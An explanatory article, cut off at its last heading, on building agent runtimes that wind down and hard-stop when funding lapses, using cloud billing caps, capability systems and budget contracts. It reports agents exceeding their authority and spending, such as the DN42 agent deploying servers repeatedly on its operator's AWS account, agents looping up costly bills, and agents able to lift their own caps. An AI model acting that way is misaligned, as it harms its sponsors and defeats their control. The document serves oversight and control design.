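# Designing agent runtimes so that a lapse in funding ends the agent gracefully

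## What it means for an agent to end when its funding stops

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as reading mail, searching databases, writing files and spending money. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits for the next question, an agent chooses each step based on the result of the last. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) contrasts agents, which pursue goals, with processes, the units in which an operating system runs ordinary programs. Foster's agents also persist, building up memory over days, sitting idle between bursts of work, and starting other agents that may outlive them. A batch job ends when its work is done, but such an agent has no obvious last step, so somebody has to decide what will end it.

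The agent runtime is the software that calls the model, executes the agent's tools, stores its state, and starts or stops the agent. The sponsor is the person or organisation that pays for the agent and is responsible for it. The host is whoever owns the machines or services the agent runs on and can refuse to serve it.

### A shop agent and its bills

Suppose the owner of a small online lamp shop has put an agent in charge of orders. The agent answers customers, tracks parcels, reorders stock and pays refunds. As the agent's sponsor, the owner pays for several things.

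The first expense is model calls, which providers charge for by the token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. If the shop agent reads two million tokens a day and writes a hundred thousand, its model calls cost $2.50 a day, or $75 over thirty days. Running the agent on Anthropic's hosted runtime costs another $0.08 for each hour a session is running, or $57.60 for thirty days without a pause. The runtime also has to store files and saved sessions, both of which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* lists among the things a working agent needs. The shop also has to pay for its mail and sales accounts, and a payment company takes a fee on each transaction. *Beyond Code Generation*, a 2026 paper on agents in software development, also counts the human attention spent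 on clarifying, reviewing, approving and debugging, which doesn't appear on any invoice.

These bills go to different hosts and may fall due at different times. If the mail account lapses first, the agent can still pay refunds but can no longer write to the people it pays. A funding lapse occurs when an agent has used up the money authorised for it or nobody renews that money. Because the bills are separate, a lapse is simplest to handle where one runtime tracks all the spending, but often none does.

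### Three endings for one refund

A customer has sent back a $60 lamp. The agent has to accept the return in the shop's order system, instruct the payment company to refund the $60, record the confirmation, return the lamp to stock and write to the customer. Its funding runs out just after it sends the payment instruction and before it records any answer.

If the agent crashes when its balance reaches zero, the provider refuses the next model call and the agent stops mid-task. The $60 refund may or may not have left the shop's account. The order system shows an open return, the customer has heard nothing, and an owner who notices the return and refunds it by hand may pay twice. Stopping with an explanation is only a little better. The agent tool described in Docker's *Budget* stops a run with a message naming the limit it crossed, so the owner would know why her agent stopped but would still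 have to discover the refund herself. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) identifies another problem with stopping on a bare "budget exceeded". The next run starts from the same point, with the same budget and no record of what the last one achieved, so a task that needs more than one budget's worth of work never finishes, however many budgets the sponsor pays for.

Suspending an agent preserves its work. In *Budgets*, a tutorial for Anthropic's hosted runtime, Avilla (2026) gave an agent a market report to write and a cap of ten cents. The session paused after eleven tool calls, with its files and conversation intact but none of the report written. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed the interrupted turn without new instructions and finished at $1.83. This is close to ideal for a market report, which can wait, but a customer is waiting for the refund. If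 the shop's owner pays three weeks late, the agent resumes where it stopped, though by then the customer may have got the $60 by complaining to her bank. If the agent then repeats its unconfirmed instruction, it pays her again. Restarting a stopped agent from its saved state, for example by paying its bill later, is called revival, and suspension is a way of ending an agent that is designed to allow it.

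A graceful end has two parts, a wind-down and a hard stop. During the wind-down, the agent may only finish, save, hand over and report. The hard stop then ends execution from outside the agent, whatever the agent does. The wind-down needs its own reserve, which ordinary work cannot spend. If the owner authorises $50 and sets aside $3 of it as the wind-down reserve, funding for ordinary work lapses once the agent has spent $47. The agent then accepts no new orders. It asks the payment company whether the $60 refund went out, records the answer, writes to the customer and leaves the owner a list of everything still open. If the payment company does not reply, the agent cannot call the instruction back. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) calls for cancelling the requests that can be cancelled, revoking the agent's access, saving a closing record and, for any action that cannot be recalled,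 writing down what would compensate for it. The shop's record would read "check whether order 311 was refunded before paying". The runtime ends the agent when the $3 is spent or the list is done.

The reserve should come out of the $50, not be added to it. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same argument for running time. If a run has a declared ceiling *W* and a reserve *r* smaller than half of it, ordinary work gets *W* − *r* and the wind-down gets *r*, so the total stays at *W*. If the runtime instead granted an extra turn after *W*, the actual limit would be *W* plus however long a summary takes, which the sponsor never agreed to. In their design, the wind-down happens at most once, and it uses no more than the reserve even if it hangs or produces nothing.

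Existing products already include parts of a graceful wind-down. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can loop until it judges its goal complete or exhausts a token budget. Near the end of that budget, according to *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026), the software inserts a different prompt, and the agent summarises its progress and the remaining work instead of starting new changes. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes another approach, in which the model sees a running countdown of its tokens and paces itself. Both approaches depend on the model's cooperation, which can make a wind-down useful but cannot guarantee a hard stop. Anthropic calls its countdown a soft hint that the model may overrun in the middle of an action, and tells developers to set a separate hard cap. A model that sees a plainly inadequate budget may also decline the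 task or stop early.

### Why let an agent end by default

The usual proposal for stopping a troublesome agent is a kill switch, which works only if somebody operates it. The legal scholar Perez (2026) illustrates this weakness in *The Law of Stop* with an accident at a Boston-area subway station in February 2026. A man fell at the foot of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

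Perez then examined 1,213 publicly reported incidents of harm involving AI. In 972 of them, nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way, and in 340 of those, a stop was available but nobody used it. The 340 figure is less certain than the 972. Two language models classified the incidents independently, and before Perez resolved their disagreements, they agreed on about 80% of judgments about what stopped the system but only 60% of those about whether a stop had been feasible. Even allowing for a large error, there were many incidents in which nobody used an available stop.

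Kill switches for agents depend on detecting a problem and responding to it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's revised procedure, in which a monitoring system alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants to automate the shutdown, which would remove the human responder but still require detection. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies detection as the harder problem, because a kill switch works only for trigger events that its designers foresaw, and an autonomous agent in a new situation may produce others.

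A funding lapse ends an agent unless someone keeps paying, whereas a kill switch leaves it running until someone intervenes. The lapse therefore stops the agent even if nobody has noticed a problem or is available to act. Process plants have long worked in a similar way. Perez describes a common design in which a loss of power or signal drives the plant towards its safe state. For agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a limited lifespan, so that an agent whose parent has gone shuts down by itself.

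A funding lapse stops an agent only when its bills go unpaid, so a harmful agent with a generous sponsor carries on. Many of Perez's incidents involved deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores, and the people running such systems had good reason to keep paying for them. A lapse is also slower than a switch. It works well for an agent that everyone has forgotten, but only if paying takes a deliberate act. If the lamp shop closed and its owner's credit card kept topping up the balance each month, the agent would go on answering the shop's mail.

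The opposite worry is that a default ending harms people who rely on the agent. An expired credit card causes the same lapse as an abandoned project, and the customer waiting for $60 suffers equally in either case. Engineers face the same danger with machines. Perez notes that an escalator's emergency stop can itself injure riders, and that cutting power to a chemical plant may cause the release the operators wanted to prevent. The standard for electrical equipment on machines therefore distinguishes immediate removal of power from a controlled stop followed by removal of power, and American workplace safety law provides for even a court-ordered shutdown to happen "in a safe and orderly manner". For an agent, a wind-down backed by a hard stop is equivalent to the controlled stop, whereas crashing when the balance reaches zero is equivalent to cutting the power immediately.

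*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further in protecting dependants. Where ending an agent would cause significant loss, it proposes narrowing what the agent may do instead of withdrawing all its authority, with notice periods that the parties fix in advance. Somebody has to fund the notice period, but a large reserve that gives customers time to make other arrangements also lets an unwanted agent keep acting for just as long. The restrictions on the wind-down therefore matter more than its length. The shop agent would pose little danger if it could only settle open returns for thirty days, but it might do more harm if it could keep purchasing without restriction.

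### Four mechanisms

A prepaid budget is a sum from which the runtime subtracts each cost, allowing no further work when nothing is left. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if every step costs at least some fixed amount *c* and the budget *B* never grows, the agent can take at most *B*/*c* steps. With $47 and a minimum of one cent a step, the shop agent stops within 4,700 steps. The proof fails if some steps are free or if money comes in, so agents that earn income need separate treatment.

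A lease is a permission that expires at a set time unless its grantor renews it. For example, the owner might let the agent run for a week at a time.

An expiring credential is a key or token that services stop accepting after a set time. When the shop agent's key to the payment company expires, the agent may still be running, but it can no longer move money.

A dead-man switch acts when an expected signal stops arriving, like the pedal that brakes a train when the driver's foot leaves it. In an agent runtime, the switch stops the agent, for example, when the owner has not confirmed this month that she still wants the agent.

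Only the prepaid budget tracks money directly. The others track time or attention, so with them a missed payment ends the agent only if somebody makes renewal depend on payment.

### Six questions for every case

Systems built for quite different purposes use these mechanisms, from cloud billing to chip licences. Six questions make them comparable.

1. What does the system measure? Avilla's session cap counts model tokens at list price, so the shop's card fees would fall outside it. Docker's budget can limit money, tokens or working time, and by default limits none of them.

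2. Who enforces the limit? A number in a settings file enforces nothing by itself. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their own software, given a limit of 120 seconds, let one attempt run for over 300, because it compared the clock with the limit only between attempts. An unrelated default eventually ended the run.

3. How fast does the limit act? Metering lag is the time between using a resource and the cost appearing where a limit can act on it. Overshoot is what the agent spends beyond the limit because of that lag and of work already under way. Avilla's ten-cent session paused at twelve cents, since the platform lets a request finish once it has begun. Two cents is trivial, but the same margin on a long request, or a lag of hours, is a different matter.

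4. What happens to state and obligations? The shop agent may have scheduled a reminder for Monday or handed a task to another agent, and either can outlast it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes that the surrounding system keep a record, which the agents cannot alter, of all work they start or delegate. A shutdown controller uses the record to cancel that work and then checks for anything that could restart. It cannot undo what has already happened outside, such as a payment the bank has made.

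5. Who holds the refill right, the authority to add money or time to an agent's allowance? In one of its workplace products, Anthropic has Claude stop at the organisation's spend limit and tell the person who asked that it could not finish. That person can only ask an administrator for more. Yet the limit also resets at the start of each month, so the allowance refills without anyone deciding that it should.

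6. Is revival possible, and who can bring it about? Saved state is what makes a handover useful, and it is also what allows a restart. If the lamp shop's agent has left behind its memory and working keys, anyone who can pay the old bill may be able to set it going again, including someone who never owned the shop.

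## Google Cloud and Azure: accounts that run out of money

Cloud providers that rent machines to agents have long experience with customers who stop paying. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure both let customers set a budget, but an ordinary budget only triggers an alert. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial* on Azure budgets, crossing the threshold sends a notification but doesn't stop the machines, so charges keep growing. Many customers prefer this because an outage can cost them more than an unexpected bill. Microsoft advises customers to remove Azure's spending limit if they run services they don't want interrupted.

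### Google Cloud: a whole project or a single service

A Google Cloud customer who wants spending to stop at the budget has two options. The blunter one is to disconnect a project, Google's container for a set of machines, services and data, from the billing account that pays for it. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* explains how to automate this. Google sends the current cost to a small program that the customer has installed, and the program disconnects the billing account if the cost exceeds the budget. Google then terminates every service in the project, including the free ones and the program itself if it runs there. Nothing restarts until somebody re-enables billing by hand.

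A comment in Google's sample code calls this step destructive, and one version of the sample starts in a simulation mode that only logs what it would have done. The guide contains no guarantee about data, so a sponsor should assume that anything the agent stored in the project may be permanently lost.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains the gentler option, which is to pause one service in one project. Only four services qualify: the Gemini API and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which give access to AI models, and Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, which run customers' code on demand. Once the estimated cost for the month passes the cap, Google refuses new requests to that service, but it lets requests already under way finish and deletes nothing.

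The cap also doesn't stop machines and storage that the customer rents continuously, so these keep costing money. If the lamp shop's agent ran on a rented machine and called Gemini, reaching a cap on Gemini would cut the agent off from its model, but its program would keep running and the shop would keep paying for the machine.

Anyone with the right permission can lift the pause by hand. The cap then won't trigger again that month unless somebody raises its amount. If nobody lifts the pause, Google does so at the start of the next month and resets the count to zero. Moving the project to another billing account also lifts the pause, but it deletes the cap.

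### Azure: the disabled subscription

Azure has a limit that stops spending, but only for customers using credit included with their subscription. According to Microsoft's *Azure spending limit*, the limit equals the credit, which is $200 for a new free account. Customers can remove the limit but cannot change its amount, and pay-as-you-go customers cannot have one. Some third-party services in Azure's marketplace can add charges even while the limit is on.

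When the credit runs out, Azure disables the subscription. It can do the same when a bill is overdue or a credit card is over its limit. According to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, Azure then deallocates the virtual machines (shuts them down and takes back the hardware) and makes storage read-only. The customer can still retrieve or delete what is there but cannot create or change anything. After 1 to 90 days, depending on the type of subscription, Azure permanently deletes the subscription. Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription* gives customers who cancel 30 to 90 days before deletion, with no charge for keeping the data.

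When an invoice goes unpaid, Azure marks the subscription as past due before disabling it. This works like a notice period, but every operation still works, so an agent can take on new work at full speed instead of winding down while its sponsor is in arrears.

Paying the bill restores almost everything. Reactivation on Azure can take up to 24 hours, after which most resources resume without further action. Subscriptions with monthly credit are reactivated at the start of the next billing period even without payment, but the customer has to redeploy the machines.

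### Metering lag and overshoot

All of these limits depend on cost data that is always out of date. Azure's cost data typically takes 8 to 24 hours to arrive, and Azure checks budgets against it every 24 hours, so a charge can go unnoticed for up to two days. Google's actual costs usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer. Its spend caps work faster because they use estimates, but Google still bills the customer for any overspending before the cap takes effect.

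The cost of this metering lag is easy to work out. Suppose an agent spends at a steady rate *r* and the lag is *L*. At time *t*, the meter shows only what the agent had spent by *t* − *L*, which is *r*(*t* − *L*). A limit of *B* therefore triggers when *r*(*t* − *L*) = *B*. By then the agent has really spent *rt*, which equals *B* + *rL*. The excess is the overshoot:

overshoot = spending rate × metering lag

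At $50 an hour and an assumed lag of six hours, the overshoot is $300. A sponsor who can afford to lose at most $1,000 must therefore set the trigger at $700. Google likewise tells customers with limited funds to set the budget below what they have. The table shows how the overshoot changes with the lag.

| Metering lag | Overshoot at $50 an hour | Trigger for a true ceiling of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
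| 10 minutes | about $8 | about $992 |
| 6 hours | $300 | $700 |
| 12 hours | $600 | $400 |
| 24 hours | $1,200 | none is low enough |

With a lag of 24 hours, the agent has spent $1,200 before the meter records any spending. The ceiling can hold only if *r* is less than the ceiling divided by *L*, which here is about $42 an hour. The formula also leaves out the cost of any work the host allows to finish after the trigger, which adds to the total.

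The spending rate causes more trouble than the lag, because an agent that can rent machines can raise it. A trigger based on last month's average will fire too late if the agent starts spending much faster. The safe value for *r* is the fastest spending rate that the agent's permissions allow.

Estimates shorten the lag but introduce errors. For the services it can estimate quickly, Google calculates at list price and ignores discounts and credits, so a customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would be cut off after $800 of real spending. N2WS's *AWS’s Billing Bug* describes a larger error, a faulty cost estimate at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that led customers to pause services and delete resources although nothing in the infrastructure had failed. Those customers acted by hand, but an automatic hard stop would have acted on the same wrong estimate without a person checking it first.

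### The DN42 bill

Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, describes an agent that spent money very quickly. DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an account on the project's website said it was a friendly AI agent and asked the administrators to register it so it could index the network. It said its deadline was the following week because its AWS key would expire then. The volunteers told it to read the registration guide.

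The agent also had full access to its operator's AWS account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it chose five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services, for the scan. It then submitted the same deployment template repeatedly, and AWS built another copy of everything each time. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The operator stopped the agent after about a day, when charges appeared on a credit card, and reported a bill of $6,531.30.

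Spread over 24 hours, that comes to about $270 an hour. According to AWS documentation quoted by Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, AWS budget information typically updates every 8 to 12 hours. At that average rate, the agent would have spent between $2,200 and $3,300 between updates. The expiring key didn't help either, because a key that remains valid for another week doesn't limit what an agent can spend in a day.

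The size of the bill, its later reduction to $1,894 and the explanation about repeated deployments all come from the operator, who had a reason to make the damage sound large because the message announcing the bill also asked for cryptocurrency donations. Lan Tian recorded the events but had no access to the AWS account. Kelly adds that the public record doesn't show whether the operator had set up any alerts. InfoQ attributes the incident to billing controls that were too slow for an agent, but the operator may equally have had no controls. AWS's documentation is better evidence than this incident that billing controls are too slow for agents.

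InfoQ also reports a larger bill, run up by attackers rather than the customer's agent. They stole access keys from a small agency's server and used them to call Claude models through AWS, spending $14,000 in one day. The agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month. Its chatbot was supposed to use a cheap model, but the stolen keys worked for every model on offer.

Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the theft, recommends controls that don't depend on billing data. An account-wide policy can refuse any request for a large machine, and an alert can fire as soon as AWS logs the request, which takes minutes, while the cost may take a day to appear. In the formula, the policy limits *r* and the alert shortens *L*. Neither keeps a running total, as Kelly points out about the policies, so an agent restricted to small machines can still rent them for months. The sponsor also needs a limit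 on total spending.

### Prepaid credit and automatic top-up

Prepaid credit for model calls avoids most of the lag, because the company that sells the calls also counts the tokens. A sponsor who buys $50 of credit gets no further calls once it is spent. The last call can still cost more than the remaining balance unless the provider reserves enough money beforehand, because the price depends on how much the model writes, which isn't known until the call ends.

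This is close to the prepaid budget that a funding lapse needs, but automatic top-up removes the limit by charging a stored credit card whenever the balance falls below a chosen level. Suppose the owner of the lamp shop sets it to add $40 whenever the balance drops to $10. Her agent's model calls cost $2.50 a day, so the provider charges her card every 16 days. If she closes the shop and forgets the agent, the charges continue until the card expires or the bank refuses them. If the agent gets stuck in a loop that costs $50 an hour, the provider charges her every 48 minutes.

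In both cases the balance never reaches zero, so she can lose as much as her card allows instead of only the $50 she paid in. She has authorized a rule to refill the account whether or not she still wants the agent. A maximum of $200 a month on top-ups would stop the loop within hours. The forgotten agent, at about $76 a month, would never reach that maximum and would keep costing her about $900 a year.

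Azure customers can make the same change by removing the spending limit from a free account, which turns it into a pay-as-you-go account when the trial ends. The sponsor of an agent that should end by default would do better to leave automatic top-up off, ask for a warning well before the credit runs out, and buy each refill manually.

### The shop agent on a cloud account

If the shop agent runs out of money on one of these clouds, the host can refuse it service, which is the most useful protection cloud billing offers. Once Azure has taken back the machine, neither the agent's instructions nor a bug in its runtime can keep it running there. This protection depends on keeping the agent away from the billing controls. Google requires a specific permission to lift a spend cap, and an agent with that permission could lift its own cap.

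Retention periods are also useful. They give the owner time to collect the agent's files, and once they end, nobody can revive the agent from the retained copy by paying an old bill. Ninety days would easily cover an owner who pays three weeks late, but the shortest period Azure allows for is one day, which is shorter than a weekend.

Neither cloud gives the agent a wind-down period. Azure disables the machines and makes storage read-only at the same time, so the agent could not record that the refund for order 311 needs checking. Google lets the current request finish, which might complete one model call but wouldn't allow the agent to ask the payment company about the refund and then write to the customer. Google sends warnings at 50%, 80% and 100% of a spend cap, but they go by email to administrators and project owners, who may not be reading their mail.

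A sponsor can partly make up for this by setting an ordinary Google budget below the spend cap. These budgets can notify a program, so the notice could start the agent's wind-down, with the cap as the hard stop for model calls. The difference between the budget and the cap would have to cover the wind-down and any overshoot caused by lag. The shop agent's model calls and runtime together cost about $4.42 a day, so a one-day lag would use up its $3 reserve before the wind-down began.

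Automatic resumption is the more dangerous flaw because it can do harm without anyone making a mistake. Suppose Google's cap stops the agent's model calls on 20 May, but its program stays on a rented machine and retries every few minutes. When Google lifts the cap on 1 June, the next retry succeeds. The agent resumes a twelve-day-old conversation in which the customer is still waiting for $60, and it may send the money again. Most cloud customers want their services back as soon as possible, and a website that returns after twelve days can just serve its next visitor. An owner who wants her agent to stay stopped has to shut down its program or revoke its keys before the new month begins.

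## KeyKOS, Telescript and Agent libOS: computing time as a limited grant

Cloud billing adds up what an agent has already used and counts it against the limit hours later. In the 1980s, some operating-system designers instead gave each program a fixed amount of processor time in advance, and the program stopped when it had used that time. The machine that granted the time also counted it, so there was no billing delay. Several research runtimes published in 2026 apply the same idea to agents and their model calls.

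The idea comes from capability security. A capability is an unforgeable reference that gives its holder the right to use a resource. On most computers, a program asks for a file by name, and the operating system checks whether the person who started the program may open it. The program can therefore use everything that person can. Similarly, the DN42 agent could rent five large servers because it had its operator's full access to AWS. In a capability system, a program can use only the resources it holds capabilities for, and it cannot create a capability by guessing a name. If the lamp shop's agent held only a capability to refund up to $100 from one payment account, it could not empty the shop's bank account, even if a customer's email persuaded it to try.

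### KeyKOS: meters and space banks

KeyKOS is an operating system that treats processor time as one of these resources. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, dates its first production use to 1983. Its designers built it for Tymnet, a commercial data network that had to run several operating systems on one machine around the clock.

Every running program in KeyKOS needs a meter, which supplies its processor time. The kernel, the small core of the system that runs with full privileges, subtracts time from the meter as the program runs. The program generally cannot reach the part of its record that holds the capability for the meter, so it cannot swap an empty meter for a full one.

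Meters also form chains, each drawing on the meter above it. According to a former developer's recollection in the mailing-list discussion *Questions about KeyKOS*, the system suspended a program as soon as any meter in its chain reached zero. It then called a meter keeper, a separate program that decided what to do next. The developer did not remember whether this was the keeper of the program's own meter or of the meter that had run out. The difference matters because a keeper that controls only an agent's meter can't resume the agent if the sponsor's meter is empty.

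A keeper could start an agent's wind-down when its meter runs out. The kernel would suspend ordinary work at once, and the keeper would run a short program that records open refunds and writes the handover. That program needs time from another meter, because the agent's own is empty. The keeper also needs strict rules about refills, because adding an hour whenever the meter runs out would be equivalent to automatic top-up on a credit card.

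Suspension leaves the program's state intact, so refilling the meter lets it resume. To end a program permanently, its owner can use a space bank, which issues storage and can reclaim everything it has issued. If the shop's agent and all its helpers get their storage from one bank, destroying that bank removes their memory, including any copies they made with its storage, without anyone having to find each file. The handover must therefore be kept in storage from a different bank, or it will be deleted too. A space bank can't reclaim anything the agent has sent to another company's computers.

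The main limitation of KeyKOS for today's agents is that its meters measure local processor time. An agent waiting for a model on another company's machine uses almost none, although the call may be its largest expense. An idle agent uses none at all, so its meter could last for years.

### Telescript: agents with permits

In the 1990s, General Magic's programming language Telescript limited what agents could consume. Its agents were programs that moved between computers with their data, for example to look for theatre tickets for their owners. Each computer's owner needed the limits because the machine had to run strangers' programs.

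Each Telescript agent carried a permit. James White, one of the language's designers, explained in his mid-1990s papers that a permit could allow or forbid particular operations, such as creating other agents. It could also cap the agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and its total spending. White's examples included a five-minute agent and a fifty-cent agent. An agent could read its permit but not expand it, and a network could restrict the permit further while the agent was visiting.

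If an agent attempted a forbidden operation, the system blocked it. If the agent exceeded its lifetime, size or spending limit, the system destroyed it. This protected the host but gave the agent no chance to report. If a Telescript agent had been destroyed just after sending the $60 refund instruction, its only record of the instruction would have been lost.

White's papers mention a way around this. An agent could impose a tighter, temporary permit on itself, and if it exceeded that permit, the system notified it instead of destroying it. The programmer of a fifty-cent agent could set a temporary limit of 47 cents and use the last three for a report. This is very close to a wind-down reserve, but it depends on the agent's own code, and an agent with a bug might never set the temporary limit. To make the wind-down dependable, the runtime has to set both limits itself.

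### Agent libOS: reserve before the call, settle after it

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that manages agents the way an operating system manages processes. A processor can stop a program between two instructions, but the price of a model call isn't known until the call ends. The runtime therefore uses an accounting method similar to a hotel's hold on a guest's credit card.

Before a model call, the runtime reserves the maximum the call could use. Suppose an agent has 30,000 tokens left and is about to make a call that could use up to 20,000. The runtime reserves 20,000, which leaves 10,000 available. If the call uses only 6,000, the runtime deducts 6,000 and releases the other 14,000, so the agent has 24,000 left.

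Reservations matter most when an agent does several things at once. If it has 30,000 tokens left and starts two calls that could each use 20,000, a simple balance check approves both, even though together they could use 40,000. With reservations, the runtime refuses the second call until the first has settled.

The runtime counts each use against the allowances of the agent and every process above it. If the shop agent starts a research agent, which starts a helper, the helper's 6,000 tokens count against all three allowances. Starting more helpers therefore doesn't give the shop agent more tokens to use.

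An agent needs a capability for each action as well as tokens. In Agent libOS, a capability specifies the resource, the permitted operations, the issuer and the holder, and may include an expiry date or a maximum number of uses. An agent can pass a capability to a helper only with the same or narrower rights. An agent without a capability for refunds cannot pay one, even if it has plenty of budget and a human approves the refund.

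The method also deals with the unconfirmed refund. Before contacting an outside service, Agent libOS saves a record of what it is about to do. After a crash, it checks how far the action got:

- If the runtime can establish that it never sent the request, it cancels the action and releases the reservation.
- If it may have sent the request, it marks the outcome as unknown. It charges the full reservation if it has no better measurement, and it does not send the request again.

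An unknown outcome also prevents a supervised task from continuing automatically. If the shop's agent crashed after sending the $60 and the owner revived it three weeks later, the runtime would wait for someone to check the refund. The runtime can query the payment company itself only if a developer has installed a procedure for that.

When someone starts a copy of an agent from a checkpoint, the runtime removes capabilities that have since expired or that their issuer has revoked. It also reserves the copy's budget from what the parent has now, rather than what it had when the checkpoint was saved.

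Agent libOS counts tokens, calls, bytes and processor time, but not money. Zhang notes that one logical call can include several attempts and that the counters don't match the provider's bill. In Zhang's tests of permissions, the runtime blocked every unauthorised effect and allowed every permitted one. Those tests don't show how closely the counters would track a sponsor's spending, so the sponsor still needs a monetary limit at the provider.

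### Dividing $10 among three sub-agents

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a system of four agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. The paper's remedy is a conservation rule, under which an agent that delegates work may not give its sub-agents budgets that add up to more than its own.

Suppose a parent has $10 and needs three sub-agents. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% for coordination and unexpected costs, so the parent keeps $1 and divides $9. It could give each sub-agent $3, or divide the money in proportion to the expected difficulty of the tasks. If it rates their difficulty at 4, 3 and 2, the sub-agents get $4, $3 and $2.

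The first sub-agent finishes after spending $2.50 and returns $1.50, so the parent now has $2.50 to distribute. If the second needs another dollar, the parent can raise its limit from $3 to $4. The sub-agents can then spend at most $2.50 + $4 + $2 = $8.50 in total, and the $1.50 still in the pool brings this to $10 again. A sub-agent with $4 can likewise start sub-agents of its own, but only out of its $4.

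Charging the whole chain, as KeyKOS and Agent libOS do, also protects the total, but it guarantees less to each sub-agent. A parent with $10 could give all three a limit of $6, and they could still spend only $10 in total. The KeyKOS discussion compares this to fractional-reserve banking, in which a bank promises depositors more than it holds. This uses money efficiently as long as the sub-agents don't all need their full limits. If two of them spend $5 each, the third gets nothing, even if it was responsible for the handover. A wind-down reserve therefore has to be money that the parent has set aside, and it shouldn't be the $1 in this example, because the parent can spend that on ordinary work.

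The conservation rule fails if an agent can copy its budget and give the same $4 to two helpers. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, uses the programming language Rust to prevent this. The budget has exactly one owner, and the compiler rejects code that tries to use it after giving it away. Each call subtracts the amount reserved for it, and no operation increases the balance, so total reservations can't exceed the starting budget. The proof covers the design, but it is still an open question whether the compiled program has the same property.

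Ye and Tan tested their rule with a team of three agents on 50 research topics and found no violations, but the rule covered only the budgets handed out, not the tokens used. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the runtime halted it. The runtime can block an agent's next call, but it can't keep the current one from exceeding the budget. In the $10 example, if each of the three sub-agents can exceed its limit by 40 cents on its last call, together they can overspend by $1.20, which is more than the parent's $1. Reserving the maximum cost of each call beforehand prevents this if the provider enforces a maximum length for the answer.

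Another of their experiments gives some idea of how limits affect quality. On 70 programming problems, agents with limits used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for agents without them. The limited agents solved 52.9% of the problems and the others 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The limited agents also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, so the reduction in tokens can't all be attributed to the token budget.

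### A reserve that pays for stopping

Stopping an agent can cost money. If it has rented machines, charges continue until they have shut down, so a controller that waits for the budget to reach zero will overspend. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works out how much of the budget to reserve for shutdown.

In this system, an agent must attach to every action a mathematical proof that it follows an agreed set of rules. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The Airlock also runs a controller that monitors the rules between the agent's actions, and the agent can't call or change this controller.

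One of their examples is an agent that runs jobs in the cloud. Let *B* be the budget, *b* the bill so far, *r* the highest rate at which the running jobs can charge, and *h* the longest time it can take to stop them. The rule is:

*b* + *rh* ≤ *B*

The term *rh* is the most that the jobs can cost while they shut down. Suppose the budget is $100, the jobs cost $20 an hour and stopping them takes up to 15 minutes. The reserve is then $20 × 0.25 = $5, so the bill must not pass $95 before shutdown begins.

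The controller doesn't watch continuously. If it checks every six minutes, it must also be sure that the rule will still hold at the next check. With *p* for the time between checks, it can wait only if:

*b* + *r*(*p* + *h*) ≤ *B*

Six minutes at $20 an hour cost $2, so the controller can wait as long as the bill is no more than $93. If it reads $92.50 and waits, the bill is at most $94.50 at the next check. The controller can't wait again, so it stops the jobs. This adds at most $5, for a final bill of at most $99.50.

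The reserve remains sufficient throughout the shutdown. After some time *u*, the bill has grown by at most *ru*, but the remaining shutdown time has shrunk by *u*, so the reserve still needed is *r*(*h* − *u*). The two changes cancel out:

*b* + *ru* + *r*(*h* − *u*) = *b* + *rh* ≤ *B*

The agent can use its remaining money poorly, but it can't spend the reserve. Suppose it wants to start a second job that also costs $20 an hour, which would double the rate to $40 and raise the reserve to $10. If the bill stands at $91, the agent would need $101, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses. At $88 it would need $98, and the Airlock allows the job (ignoring the few seconds it takes to start). But waiting six minutes would then require $102, so the controller stops the jobs immediately.

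The contract also has a deadline, which works in the same way. The controller reserves enough time to stop the jobs, and when the time is nearly up, it stops them and closes the contract. If only the money is short, it stops the jobs but leaves the contract open so the agent can still do something cheaper.

These guarantees hold even for a hostile agent, but they depend on the figures assumed for outside systems. If the cloud provider took an hour to stop the jobs instead of 15 minutes, a shutdown that began at $95 would end at $115. The example also assumes that the controller can read the current bill. With a metering lag of six hours, the bill could exceed the reading by $120, more than the whole budget. The method is therefore much better suited to a runtime that counts its own costs than to one that relies on a cloud provider's billing data.

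The reserve pays only for stopping the jobs. The shop's agent also needs money to check on the refund and write its handover, so its sponsor would add the wind-down reserve *w* to the rule:

*b* + *rh* + *w* ≤ *B*

With *w* at $3, the controller could wait only while the bill was no more than $90.

### A limit that nothing enforced

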